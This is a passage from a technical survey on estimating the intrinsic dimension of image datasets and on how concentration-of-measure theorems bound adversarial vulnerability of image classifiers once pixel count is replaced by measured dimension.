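The MNIST values are the highest estimates Stanczuk and colleagues obtained from 500 images of each digit, and many images gave lower ones. They argue that curvature and errors in the network tend to add apparent perpendicular directions, which lowers the estimate, and that a large overestimate is unlikely. Their test on the unevenly covered 10-dimensional sphere partly supports this. The maximum over 1,000 points was 10 when coverage was moderately uneven and 7 when the points were very crowded.

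Later tests contradict the claim that large overestimates are unlikely. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, applied the method to artificial data and often got almost the full ambient dimension. The average estimate was 800 for a 200-dimensional set in 800-dimensional space, and 40 for a 10-dimensional set in 100-dimensional space. They found that a few singular values are sometimes much larger than the rest, so the largest drop comes right after them and the method counts hardly any perpendicular directions. When they chose the cut-off from a range over which the estimate stayed stable, the averages became 207 and 10.

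Taking the maximum over 500 images selects this kind of error. On MNIST the failure cannot have been complete, since the estimate was 152 rather than 784, but smaller overestimates could have gone unnoticed. The argument for taking the maximum also assumes that all images of a digit lie on one connected manifold. If some 9s vary in more ways than others, the maximum describes only those that vary in the most ways.

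### Reading the dimension from the effect of noise

Kamkari and colleagues proposed a different estimator, FLIPD, which uses the density of the noisy data at the image itself. Noise of size σ spreads each data point over a region of pixel space with volume proportional to σⁿ. The amount of data close enough to contribute to the density at x is proportional to σ^d. The density at x is therefore proportional to σ^(d−n), and

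d ≈ n + ∂ log p_σ(x) / ∂ log σ.

For a line in a plane, halving the noise doubles the density on the line. For a 130-dimensional manifold among 784 pixels, halving the noise multiplies the density by 2⁶⁵⁴. Nobody has to compute such numbers, because the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density spreads under random noise, expresses the derivative through the score s:

FLIPD(x) = n + σ² · (div s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²),

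where div s is the sum of the rates at which each component of s changes along its own axis.

Kamkari and colleagues proved that the formula gives the right dimension as σ goes to zero, but only for flat manifolds. In *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) extended the proof to curved manifolds and to several manifolds with gaps between them. They also showed that d is the rate at which the log probability of a small ball around x grows with the log of its radius. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the same rate. The two approaches would therefore agree with unlimited data, a perfect network and vanishing noise, so their disagreement on MNIST must come from the finite data, the network or the scale.

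Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, derived FLIPD's errors at a fixed noise level σ. The gap between the ideal FLIPD value and d shrinks in proportion to σ². The mean squared error from having only N images is of order 1/(N·σ^d). Over a wide range of noise levels, no other estimator of the same quantity from those images can reduce the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. N·σ^d is roughly the number of images within distance σ of a given one. With 60,000 images and σ at half of the data's overall scale, that number is about 1 at 16 dimensions and about 4 × 10⁻³⁵ at 130.

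Diffusion models therefore do not remove the shortage of neighbours. Seo and colleagues show that for a network that fits the training images exactly, FLIPD reduces to an average over the training images Xᵢ:

FLIPD(x) = Σ wᵢ · ‖Xᵢ − x‖² / σ²,

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−‖Xᵢ − x‖²/2σ²). If x is itself a training image and all the others are much farther away than σ, nearly all the weight falls on x, at distance zero, and the estimated dimension is zero. An actual network gives a sensible value because it does not fit the images exactly. It fills the space between them in a way that depends on its architecture. Stanczuk and colleagues credit this built-in tendency for their method's accuracy in high dimensions. For artificial squares and blobs, we can check that the network fills the gaps correctly, but for photographs we can't.

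### What FLIPD gives for images

Kamkari and colleagues used a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer, and got average dimension estimates of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They plotted the estimate against the noise level and took the value at the bend where the curve flattens out. The MNIST average is close to the range that Stanczuk and colleagues found with a different formula and network, which is some reason to take an estimate above 100 seriously at these noise levels.

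The agreement disappeared when Kamkari and colleagues switched to UNets, the convolutional networks that most image generators of this kind use. The curves had no bend, or had one at a negative dimension, even though the UNets produced much better pictures. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that UNets are better at removing noise from fine detail than from broad patterns. They acknowledge that FLIPD's estimates for images depend strongly on the architecture.

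For CIFAR-10 they therefore published only a ranking of images, from plain to detailed. Its rank correlation with the images' compressed PNG file sizes is 0.82, compared with about 0.3 for two nearest-neighbour methods. They also ranked 512 × 512 photographs, using the compressed representation inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. A good ranking is useful for comparing images, but the theorems about adversarial examples depend on the value of the dimension, which FLIPD doesn't estimate reliably for colour photographs.

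In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) explains why FLIPD loses accuracy when the codimension is large. Near the manifold, the log density curves downward at a rate of 1/σ² in every perpendicular direction and hardly at all along the manifold. FLIPD adds up all these curvatures, multiplies the sum by σ² and subtracts the result from n. For a 100-dimensional manifold among CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, that means subtracting 2,972 from 3,072. If the network overstates every perpendicular curvature by 1 percent, the estimate drops by about 30.

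Osada instead counts the directions in which the curvature is below a cut-off, such as a tenth of 1/σ². An error of 1 percent doesn't move a direction across the cut-off, so small errors no longer accumulate. In Osada's test on a mixture of curved 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional sets in 3,072-dimensional space, the average error was 1,241 dimensions for FLIPD and 5 for Osada's method.

Tempczyk and colleagues had already used their Intrinsic Dimension Recovery tests, also from 2026, to draw attention to the problem. The tests place simple shapes with known dimensions in the space of Fashion-MNIST images. Osada found that on one of these shapes, a funnel, FLIPD's average error rose from 0.36 in the original three-dimensional space to 1.61 in 784 dimensions, while the error of the filtered count rose from 0.32 to 0.66. On a moon-shaped surface in 784 dimensions, however, FLIPD was more accurate,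 with an error of 0.28 against 0.69 for the filtered count.

The filtered count depends on a clear gap between small and large curvatures. Osada's artificial data have one, but in photographs the amount of variation may fall gradually from one direction to the next, down to almost nothing. Osada says it is still unclear whether a well-trained network captures the true curvatures of complex real data. Like Kamkari and colleagues, Osada reports only rankings for CIFAR-10 and larger photographs.

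### The dimension depends on the scale

Kamkari and colleagues demonstrated the effect of scale with a Gaussian cloud in ten dimensions. Its standard deviation is 0.01 in three directions, 1 in three more and about 32 in the remaining four. At the centre of such a cloud, the FLIPD formula simplifies to

Σ vᵢ / (vᵢ + σ²),

where vᵢ is the variance in direction i. A direction counts fully if its standard deviation is much larger than σ, counts as one half if the two are equal, and hardly counts if it is much smaller. With σ = 0.001 the sum is almost 10, with σ = 0.1 it is 7, and with σ = 6 it is about 4. Each value is a correct description of the cloud at that scale.

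The estimates for MNIST probably differ mainly because the methods measure variation at different scales. Stanczuk and colleagues' diffusion model goes down to noise with a standard deviation of 0.009 per pixel, about two of the 255 steps between black and white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that level, slight variations in the edge of a pen stroke count as dimensions. FLIPD's estimate of 130 uses a noise level about a third of the pixel values' standard deviation, or about 0.1 on the same scale. Nearest-neighbour methods can't measure variation at scales smaller than the distance between a digit and the most similar other digit in the dataset, so they largely miss directions with little variation.

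A coarser scale can also raise the estimated dimension. Stanczuk and colleagues tested a long curve that winds through all 100 directions of its space. Close up, the curve is a line, and their method gave a dimension of 1. A method that fits a single flat subspace to the whole curve gave 98. Photographs of an object moving across the frame trace a similar path, because each new position changes a different set of pixels.

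Leung and colleagues define the dimension in their theorems by letting the noise go to zero, but this limit has little meaning for digital photographs. It gives a dimension of either zero or n, and useful answers lie between the two. Stored pixel values come in fixed steps, so at the finest scale the possible images are isolated points and the dimension is zero. Before rounding, every pixel value contains some independent sensor noise, so the dimension is n.

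Kadkhodaie and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension at scale r as 1 plus the logarithm of the number of balls of radius r needed to cover all the images. For a flat d-dimensional set of diameter R, this is roughly d·log(R/r) rather than d, so it is not directly comparable with the other estimates. The definition also covers data that vary in every direction but look low-dimensional at scale r.

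Experiments by Kadkhodaie and colleagues provide indirect evidence that photographs are low-dimensional in this sense. They trained networks to denoise images of faces and bedrooms without giving the noise level as an input, and these networks did as well as ones that received it. This is what we would expect if the images vary appreciably in only a few directions, because almost everything in the other directions of a noisy picture would then be noise, and one picture would be enough to measure its strength. The result is consistent with a dimension far below n but doesn't provide an estimate of it.

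### The dimension also differs between images

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so if the 1s in MNIST really have 66 dimensions and the 9s have 152, the whole dataset can't be one connected manifold. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2023), Brown and colleagues proposed that image datasets are instead unions of manifolds that may have different dimensions. Leung and colleagues also assume a union of manifolds, with gaps between them. Assuming gaps is a simplification even for digits, because a 4 can change gradually into a 9 through shapes that someone could have written.

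The estimates also vary between single images. Kamkari and colleagues rank 1s lowest among the digits and 8s highest, roughly the order Stanczuk and colleagues found. Among photographs, objects on plain backgrounds rank low and cluttered or heavily textured scenes rank high. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, also consider it likely that real data have varying dimension, and note that results that assume a single dimension may not apply to such data.

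Some of the variation in estimated dimension comes from the network. Diffusion models sometimes memorise a training image and reproduce it almost exactly. Osada compared memorised and new CIFAR-10 pictures from one model, matched for visual complexity by PNG file size. The memorised pictures had much lower estimated dimensions, and a randomly chosen one had a lower estimate than a randomly chosen new picture 99.87 percent of the time. Near a memorised picture, the network behaves as if the picture had no close variants, even when many exist.

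### Can anyone test whether images lie on a manifold?

A smooth curve can pass through any finite collection of images, so a meaningful test for a low-dimensional manifold has to limit how sharply the manifold may bend and how large it may be. Charles Fefferman, Sanjoy Mitter and Hariharan Narayanan developed such a test in 2016. Kiani and colleagues report that the number of samples needed for tests of this kind grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, which makes them feasible for a handful of dimensions but impractical for several dozen.

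*Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) tests a weaker condition. Its procedure looks for a smooth surface and certifies, with a stated confidence, that every possible data point lies within a certain distance of the surface and that every point of the surface lies within the same distance of the data. If it can't establish both, it issues no certificate. A certificate does not prove that the data form a manifold or that they have the same dimension as the surface. For example, a thin ribbon is two-dimensional, but it would pass as a line if the permitted distance is larger than its width.

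Even this weaker guarantee can't be obtained for ordinary photograph datasets. The procedure requires at least two independent noisy recordings of each scene, and these datasets contain only one. It also requires a lower bound on the probability near each possible image, which has to come from outside the data. Suppose a ball of radius t around any image contains at least a fraction t²⁰ of the data, as expected in about 20 dimensions. Under Choi's formula, covering the data to within half of their overall scale, with a 5 percent risk of error, then takes about 5 × 10¹³ images. The manifold hypothesis for photographs therefore remains a modelling assumption, which is easier to defend at some scales than at others.

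### Which scale matters for a perturbation of size ε

Suppose an adversary can move an image by a Euclidean distance of ε. If the images have a standard deviation much larger than ε in some direction, the adversary can cross only a small part of the data's range, so that direction counts as a dimension. If the standard deviation is much smaller than ε, the adversary can push the image well beyond anything in the dataset, so the data effectively has no extent in that direction. The relevant dimension is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the images vary by more than ε.

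In the FLIPD formula, this corresponds to σ ≈ ε. Noise with standard deviation σ per pixel has a total length of about σ√n, but it moves the picture by only about σ along any one direction. That smaller distance is the one to compare with the variation of the data. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, the Euclidean distance can reach the limit times √n, which on MNIST is 2.8 for a limit of 0.1.

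By this standard, the diffusion estimates come from too fine a scale. When Gilmer and colleagues attacked an ordinary MNIST network, the nearest errors were at an average distance of 1.3. That is about 140 times the noise level of 0.009 in the model that gave 66 to 152 dimensions, and about twelve times the noise level at which FLIPD gave 130. Shafahi and colleagues use an even coarser scale, a budget of ε = 10, as an illustration for larger photographs. The diffusion estimates therefore include many directions in which digits vary by far less than the adversary can move them.

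As with the winding curve, the dimension could in principle rise again at a coarser scale. The nearest-neighbour estimates suggest that this doesn't happen for MNIST, since they use larger distances and fall between 7 and 15, a range where their downward bias is modest. For a vulnerability bound on MNIST with ε around 1, a dimension in the low tens is therefore a better guess than 150. ImageNet has no reliable finer-scale estimate to compare with, so the nearest-neighbour value of about 43 remains a rough minimum even at the scale of ε.

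## What happens to sphere and Gaussian bounds when effective dimension replaces pixel count?

The simplest vulnerability bounds assume that data is spread evenly over a sphere or follows a Gaussian distribution. In both cases, the guarantees become much weaker when we replace the pixel count with a dimension measured on images. It is harder to say whether this substitution is valid, because high-dimensional data does not always concentrate.

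### A bound for every classifier on the sphere

Shafahi and colleagues start with data on a sphere of radius 1 in n-dimensional space. Take one class, c, and let V be its highest density relative to the uniform density on the sphere. A class spread evenly over the whole surface has V = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of it has V = 10. Suppose that the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the surface, a condition that at most one class can fail. Then, with probability at least

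1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

a random member of the class either has the wrong label already or has a point with a different label within distance ε.

The proof takes four steps:

1. The points with labels other than c cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By Lévy's theorem, at most a share √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface lies outside the ε-expansion of this region.
3. A member of c is safe only if it lies outside the expansion. Inside, it has either the wrong label or a neighbour with a different label.
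4. The density of the class is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, so the safe area holds at most V times its share of the surface. Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

The result does not depend on how the classifier works or on the shape of its decision boundaries. The distance ε is measured along the surface, but the result also holds for the usual measures of an attack's size, because neither the straight-line distance between two points nor the largest change in one coordinate can exceed the length of the path between them.

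For a 99 percent guarantee, the subtracted term has to equal 0.01, which gives

ε = √(2·ln(62.7·V)/(n − 1)).

With V = 1, this is 2.88/√(n − 1), somewhat more than the 2.33/√n that a hemisphere actually needs, because the exponential formula overstates how much remains outside.

### The same bound with measured dimensions

A sphere in n-dimensional space has dimension n − 1. If the data fill a round sphere of dimension d, then d replaces n − 1 in the bound. The table gives the perturbation size that guarantees 99 percent vulnerability on a sphere of radius 1, calculated first from the pixel count and then from the estimates of intrinsic dimension.

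| Dataset and source of d | n − 1 | ε from n − 1 | d | ε from d | Growth, √((n − 1)/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neighbour distances | 783 | 0.10 | 13 | 0.80 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, neighbour distances | 3,071 | 0.052 | 26 | 0.56 | 11 |
| ImageNet, neighbour distances | 150,527 | 0.0074 | 43 | 0.44 | 59 |
| MNIST, diffusion model | 783 | 0.10 | 152 | 0.23 | 2.3 |

In high dimensions, two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.57 apart along the surface, a quarter of the way round. If d is the pixel count, the theorem implies that ImageNet images are vulnerable to a change of half a percent of that distance. With d = 43, the change grows to 28 percent, and for MNIST with d = 13 it is 51 percent. A change that large would move a digit about halfway towards an unrelated digit, so it can't be considered a small perturbation.

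These figures still make the theorem look stronger than it is, because V = 1 means that every class covers the whole sphere. If ten classes share the surface equally, V = 10, and the 13-dimensional guarantee needs ε = 1.00 instead of 0.80. For a thousand equal classes and d = 43, the required ε rises from 0.44 to 0.72.

Errors in d have a reduced effect because the bounds depend only on its square root. If ImageNet had 430 dimensions instead of 43, the guaranteed perturbation would be 0.14, still 19 times the value from the pixel count. The substitution also removes most of the difference between datasets. With pixel counts, the bound for ImageNet is 14 times tighter than the one for MNIST, but with the distance-based dimensions it is less than twice as tight.

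The values in the ε-from-d column don't follow from the original theorem. A 13-dimensional surface has zero area within the 783-dimensional sphere, so a class confined to that surface has infinite V and the theorem guarantees nothing. To get 0.80, we have to assume that the data fill a round 13-dimensional sphere, which an estimate of d can't establish.

### Many dimensions without concentration

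If data is spread evenly along a line of length L, expanding one half of the line by ε covers a share 1/2 + ε/L of the data, so covering 99 percent takes ε = 0.49L. Adding dimensions does not necessarily reduce the required ε. For a uniformly filled 43-dimensional slab with one side of length 10 and 42 sides of length 1, expanding one half, cut at the midpoint of the long side, still takes ε = 4.9 to cover 99 percent. This is about the typical distance between two random points in the slab. On a sphere with the same number of dimensions, the required ε would be less than a third of the typical distance between two random points on the sphere.

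Gaps in the data have the same effect as length. Vladimir Pestov's *Intrinsic dimension of a dataset* describes data on two parallel copies of a high-dimensional unit sphere, a distance 1 apart. Each copy holds half of the probability, and expanding one by ε reaches none of the other until ε = 1, however many dimensions the spheres have. A classifier with its decision boundary midway between the copies is safe from every perturbation shorter than 0.5.

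Suppose, however, that the classifier mislabels 1 percent of one sphere. That sphere does concentrate on its own, so almost all its points lie close to an error. Separation between classes therefore protects a perfect classifier but not an imperfect one, unless the individual classes also fail to concentrate. It therefore makes sense to look for the conditions that make a single class concentrate.

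### Curvature as a condition for concentration

One sufficient condition is positive Ricci curvature. Ricci curvature measures how strongly shortest paths that start out side by side draw together, summed over all the directions perpendicular to the direction of travel. On a d-dimensional sphere of radius r, there are d − 1 such directions and each contributes 1/r², so the Ricci curvature is (d − 1)/r². The sphere's concentration function depends on dimension through this curvature, which also depends on the radius.

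Mikhail Gromov extended Lévy's theorem from spheres to other closed manifolds. As stated in *Rigidity for critical points in the Lévy-Gromov inequality* (2016), the Gromov–Lévy inequality compares a manifold whose Ricci curvature has a positive lower bound with the round sphere whose Ricci curvature equals that bound. A set on the manifold has at least as much boundary, relative to total volume, as a cap on the sphere that encloses the same share of the volume. When a set expands, its volume grows at a rate equal to the size of its boundary, so no set on the manifold grows more slowly than a cap with the same share. *Gromov's Problem* (2016) bounds the concentration function by applying this to sets that hold at least half of the volume.

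If a d-dimensional data manifold has Ricci curvature of at least (d − 1)/r² everywhere, and the data cover it evenly, the values in the table therefore apply once multiplied by r. The curvature condition also means that no two points can be more than πr apart, so the perturbation from this theorem is at least a quarter of the manifold's diameter at d = 13 and at least 14 percent of it at d = 43. The comparison with a sphere can underestimate the adversary's reach. *Quantitative isoperimetry à la Levy-Gromov* (2017) shows that a manifold whose sets grow almost as slowly as the sphere's must have a diameter close to πr.

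The slab fails the condition because it is flat. Versions of the inequality exist for zero and negative curvature, but they need an upper limit on the diameter. The slab also shows that they can't guarantee a perturbation that shrinks as d grows. Smoothness is less of an obstacle. *Isoperimetric problems and lower bounds on curvature* (2025) describes an extension to a class of non-smooth spaces, though comparison with the sphere still requires a positive curvature bound.

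There is no obvious reason to expect photographs to satisfy the curvature condition. For example, images of a moving object trace a winding path through pixel space, and this path has zero Ricci curvature however sharply it bends. Because the path winds, an adversary can take a shortcut by moving in a straight line through pixel space instead of following it. How much this helps depends on how the surface folds, which neither d nor the Ricci curvature determines.

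### From curvature to classification errors

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, combined these conditions into one theorem about classifiers. The theorem describes each class by a number σ, its "natural noise level", and requires the class's distribution μ to satisfy Talagrand's transportation inequality. This means that μ can be rearranged into any other distribution ν by moving probability a root-mean-square distance of at most σ·√(2K), where K is the relative entropy of ν with respect to μ, a standard measure of how much they differ.

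A short argument, due to Katalin Marton, turns this into a vulnerability bound. Let B be the set of points that the classifier gets wrong, and let C be the set of safe points, which are all more than ε away from B. Gathering all the probability into B has a relative entropy of log(1/μ(B)), and gathering it into C has log(1/μ(C)). We can move probability from B to C by way of μ, and the total distance must exceed ε, so

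ε < σ·√(2·log(1/μ(B))) + σ·√(2·log(1/μ(C))).

If the safe share μ(C) is large, the second term is small and ε can't be much larger than the first term. Solving for μ(C) gives Dohmatob's theorem. Once ε exceeds ε₀ = σ·√(2·log(1/μ(B))), the safe share is at most exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)). With an error rate of 1 percent, ε₀ is 3.03σ, and when ε reaches 6.07σ, at most 1 percent of the class is safe.

The dimension doesn't appear in this statement, because everything depends on σ. Dohmatob gives its value for several kinds of data:

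- For an even distribution on a d-dimensional sphere of radius r, σ = r/√(d − 1). For any closed manifold with positive Ricci curvature, σ is one over the square root of the smallest curvature.
- For a Gaussian distribution, σ is the standard deviation in the direction with the largest variance.
- For other densities on a manifold, the Ricci curvature and the downward curvature of the log density may be added together. A flat surface is therefore acceptable if the density falls off from its centre at least as steeply as a Gaussian.

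The conditions tolerate some irregularity, but it weakens the guarantee. If the density departs from one of these shapes by a factor that varies tenfold across the class, σ can be ten times as large. If the class forms two clusters with almost nothing between them, the factor must vary so much that the guarantee becomes useless.

Dohmatob's bound is also somewhat looser because it is more general. For the concentric spheres in 500 dimensions that Gilmer and colleagues studied, it limits the average distance to an error to 0.19 at a 1 percent error rate, while their formula gives 0.10. According to *Isoperimetric and Concentration Inequalities* (2009), Dominique Bakry and Michel Ledoux proved a sharper result under the same curvature conditions, showing that sets grow at least as fast as in a Gaussian distribution. Their result reduces the 6.07σ above to 4.65σ.

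Dohmatob tested this on real data by attacking an MNIST network that was 98 percent accurate. As the attack budget rose, accuracy fell slowly and then collapsed, as the theorem predicts for concentrated data. Dohmatob took this as a sign that MNIST might be concentrated too. But a network can be fragile for other reasons, so one network's curve is weak evidence about the dataset.

### For Gaussian data, only the largest variance counts

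The Gaussian case can be worked out exactly. Suppose first that all n coordinates are independent with variance 1, and let Φ(z) be the probability that one of them is below z. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* states that a set with probability a has an ε-expansion with probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε).

The slowest-growing sets are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat cut. The formula does not include the pixel count n, which matters only when we compare ε with the length of a typical data point, √n.

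Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the inequality to Gaussians with unequal variances. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of every pixel and the covariance of every pair, and let λmax be the largest variance in any direction. We can produce such data by stretching a standard Gaussian, and a step of length δ before stretching has a length of at most √λmax·δ afterwards. A step of ε in the stretched space therefore reaches at least as much probability as a step of ε/√λmax did before, and the guarantee becomes

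Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε/√λmax).

A half-space that cuts across the direction with the largest variance attains this limit exactly. Expanding it from 50 to 99 percent takes ε = 2.33·√λmax. The typical norm, meaning the distance of a data point from the average, is √(tr Σ), where tr Σ is the total variance. Dividing one by the other gives

ε / typical norm = 2.33 / √(tr Σ/λmax).

The quantity under the root is the *effective rank*. If all variances are equal, the effective rank is n, and for n = 3,072 pixel values the required perturbation is 0.042 of the typical norm. If one direction holds a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4 regardless of the pixel count, and the required perturbation is larger than the typical norm.

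Published measurements usually give a different quantity, the *participation ratio* PR = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²). It restricts the effective rank to a range. The sum of the squared variances, tr(Σ²), is at most λmax·tr Σ, so PR is at least tr Σ/λmax. It is also at least λmax², so PR is at most (tr Σ/λmax)². Together,

√PR ≤ effective rank ≤ PR.

The effective rank equals PR if the variance is spread evenly over a few directions and is zero in the rest. It is close to √PR if one direction has much more variance than any other and the remaining variance is spread thinly over very many directions.

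Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a participation ratio of about 10 for single classes of CIFAR-10 and about 20 for ImageNet. The effective rank of a CIFAR-10 class is therefore between 3.2 and 10, and the 99 percent guarantee needs a perturbation of 0.74 to 1.3 times the typical norm. For ImageNet, the perturbation is 0.52 to 1.1 times the typical norm. If the variances fall off smoothly, the perturbation is probably in the upper part of its range. For example, variances proportional to 1/j^1.3 for the j-th direction also give a participation ratio of 10, with an effective rank of 3.6 and a perturbation of 1.2 times the typical norm. An adversary with a budget equal to the typical norm could replace many pictures in the class with the class average, so a guarantee at that distance has little to do with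 adversarial examples.

For a small, fixed perturbation, the theorem also guarantees much less when the effective rank is low. Suppose a classifier gets 5 percent of a class wrong and the adversary may move each picture by 5 percent of the typical norm. With 3,072 equal variances, the theorem guarantees that at least 87 percent of the class is within reach of an error. With an effective rank between 3.2 and 10, it guarantees only 6 to 7 percent, barely more than the 5 percent already misclassified.

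### Does a limit per pixel bring the pixel count back?

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel instead of the Euclidean distance. For these attacks, a corollary in Dohmatob's paper reintroduces the pixel count n by dividing the necessary change per pixel by √n when the data lie in flat space. This step is wrong because a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can be concentrated in one pixel, changing it by as much as ε and not just ε/√n. If the step were correct, it would restore the strong guarantee for high resolutions.

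A classifier that errs whenever one particular pixel is too bright is a counterexample. If the pixels are independent Gaussians and an adversary can change each by at most ε, it can brighten that pixel by only ε, and changing the others doesn't help. Prescott and colleagues prove that error sets of this kind grow the slowest under a per-pixel limit, and that the guarantee is the same Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε) as for Euclidean distance.

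Their simulation confirms this. In a sample with 784 independent coordinates of variance 1, they found a half-space containing half of the points. Expanding it by 1 in every coordinate covered 84 percent of the points and left 16 percent outside, whereas Dohmatob's corollary would allow at most a fraction e⁻³⁶⁰ outside.

### How far to trust the Gaussian calculation

Photographs are not Gaussian, so the calculation can err in either direction. It is fairly accurate in the two-sphere example, giving ε = 1.16 for a 99 percent guarantee when the true value is 1. The separation there has a variance of 1/4 and the total variance is 5/4, so the effective rank is 5. The participation ratio approaches 25 as the dimension grows, and in that limit 5 is the lowest effective rank it permits.

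The Gaussian formula with effective rank fails badly when the data form many separate clusters. A thousand tight clusters, each at distance 1 from all the others, have equal variance in 999 directions, so the effective rank is 999 and the formula gives ε = 0.05. But expanding half of the clusters by anything less than about 1 reaches none of the rest. A high effective rank therefore doesn't prove concentration. A low one is better evidence against it, because it means the data are widely spread in some direction. Cutting across that direction usually produces a half that grows slowly when expanded, unless the variance there comes mostly from a few outliers.

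The calculation also doesn't limit how fragile an actual classifier can be. The bound describes the most robust border, which cuts across the direction of greatest variance. Suppose a classifier's decision depends on a direction that holds a ten-thousandth of the total variance, and its border splits a Gaussian class in half. Then 99 percent of the class lies either on a given side of the border or within 0.023 times the typical norm of it. That distance is 32 to 56 times smaller than the bound for a CIFAR-10 class. The nearby errors of Gilmer and colleagues' MNIST network fit this pattern.

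### Defining dimension by concentration

All these difficulties arise because we estimate one property, the number of local directions, to predict another. Pestov proposed in 2007 to define dimension by concentration in the first place. In this approach, a *feature* is any function on the data whose value changes no faster than the distance between data points. On concentrated data, every feature is nearly constant for almost all points. Pestov sets out three axioms for a measure of dimension:

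- It goes to infinity for a sequence of datasets exactly when they concentrate ever more strongly.
- It is nearly equal for two datasets if every feature of one closely matches a feature of the other.
- It grows in proportion to n for the n-dimensional unit sphere.

The axioms have an odd consequence, which is that a single point has infinite dimension. All features of a point are constant, and a strongly concentrated dataset is hard to distinguish from one. The *concentration dimension*, which satisfies all three axioms, comes directly from the concentration function:

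dim = 1 / [2·∫ α(ε) dε]², with the integral running from 0 to 1.

For the two parallel spheres, α is 1/2 up to ε = 1, so the concentration dimension is 1 however high the ordinary dimension is. For a Gaussian with a typical norm of 1, extending the integral to infinity gives 1.57 times the effective rank, so the effective rank is a concentration dimension for Gaussian data, up to a constant factor.

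In a second paper, *An axiomatic approach to intrinsic dimension of a dataset* (2007), Pestov proved what amounts to a vulnerability bound, years before anyone used the term "adversarial example" for images. If a feature splits the data into equal halves at some threshold, at least a fraction 1 − 2α(γ) of the data has feature values within γ of that threshold. So no classifier of this kind has a wide margin on a dataset with a high concentration dimension.

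Nobody can compute the concentration dimension for a large set of photographs. Pestov showed that finding a closely related quantity, the largest gap between two sizeable parts of a finite dataset, is an NP-complete problem, for which no efficient method is known. He also estimates that representing a manifold well takes a sample of thousands of points in one dimension, tens of thousands in two and millions in three. Noise also distorts the result. A million noisy copies of a single point in 50 dimensions are almost all far apart, so their concentration dimension comes out at no more than 1.125 when it should be infinite.

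An older measure by Edgar Chávez and colleagues is much easier to compute. It divides the squared mean distance between random pairs of data points by twice the variance of those distances. The value is high when all pairs are about equally far apart, which happens in concentrated data but also in the thousand clusters. For the two parallel spheres, it approaches 49 as the dimension grows. Pestov gives 98, apparently because he leaves out the factor of two. For Gaussian data with many comparable variances, the measure is approximately the participation ratio, so it overstates concentration in the same way, with values up to the square of the effective rank.

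Hanika, Schneider and Stumme (2018), in *Intrinsic Dimension of Geometric Data Sets*, followed Pestov's suggestion to restrict the features to a chosen set that a computer can evaluate. For each share α of the data that one is willing to ignore, they find the feature whose remaining values spread over the widest interval. They cap these widths at 1, average them over all α to get Δ, and define the dimension as 1/Δ². This dimension satisfies a revised set of axioms and still grows in proportion to n on the sphere. Pestov later called the setting more refined and realistic in the textbook *Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019).

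The dimension then depends on the chosen features. Suppose the images in a CIFAR-10 class were Gaussian with equal variance in every pixel, scaled to a typical norm of 1. With the 3,072 pixel values as the only features, the definition gives a dimension of about 1,200. Adding a feature for the position along the direction of greatest variance lowers the dimension to between 2 and 5 if the effective rank is between 3.2 and 10. The value of 1,200 would support a strong vulnerability bound only for classifiers that base their decision on a single pixel.

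## Does the pixel-cube bound survive when image classes fill almost no volume?

Photographs lie in the pixel cube, not on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the cube includes neither the pixel count nor the intrinsic dimension. It depends on the data only through U, a class's highest density relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. A class that fills little volume must be dense in the region it occupies, so low-dimensional data weaken the theorem by raising U.

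### The cube theorem

Take a class c, and suppose, as for the sphere, that the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the space. A random member of the class is then misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem as printed has exp(−2πε²). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified this as a typo, since the proof in the appendix gives exp(−πε²). The printed version is false. If a class covers a high-dimensional cube evenly and the classifier cuts the cube in half at right angles to its main diagonal, the share of safe points at ε = 2 is about twice what the printed formula allows.

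The proof borrows the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and carries it over to the cube:

1. Draw n independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and replace each value z by its cumulative probability Φ(z). The resulting points cover the cube evenly.
2. The curve of Φ is never steeper than 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Two Gaussian points at distance √(2π)·ε therefore land at most ε apart in the cube.
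3. The rest follows the proof for the sphere. By the Gaussian inequality, at least a share Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube lies within ε of a label other than c. The volume left over is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), and the class can have at most U times that much of its probability there.

With U = 1, a 99 percent guarantee requires a perturbation of size ε ≈ 0.95 at any resolution. Spread evenly over all pixel values, this perturbation changes each one by 1.7 percent of its range for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 percent for ImageNet, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. But U equals 1 only if every pixel is independent random noise.

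Moderate clustering hardly weakens the theorem. If U is a million, the 99 percent guarantee still requires only ε = 2.24, because ε grows roughly as √(ln U/π). The theorem becomes useless only if U grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

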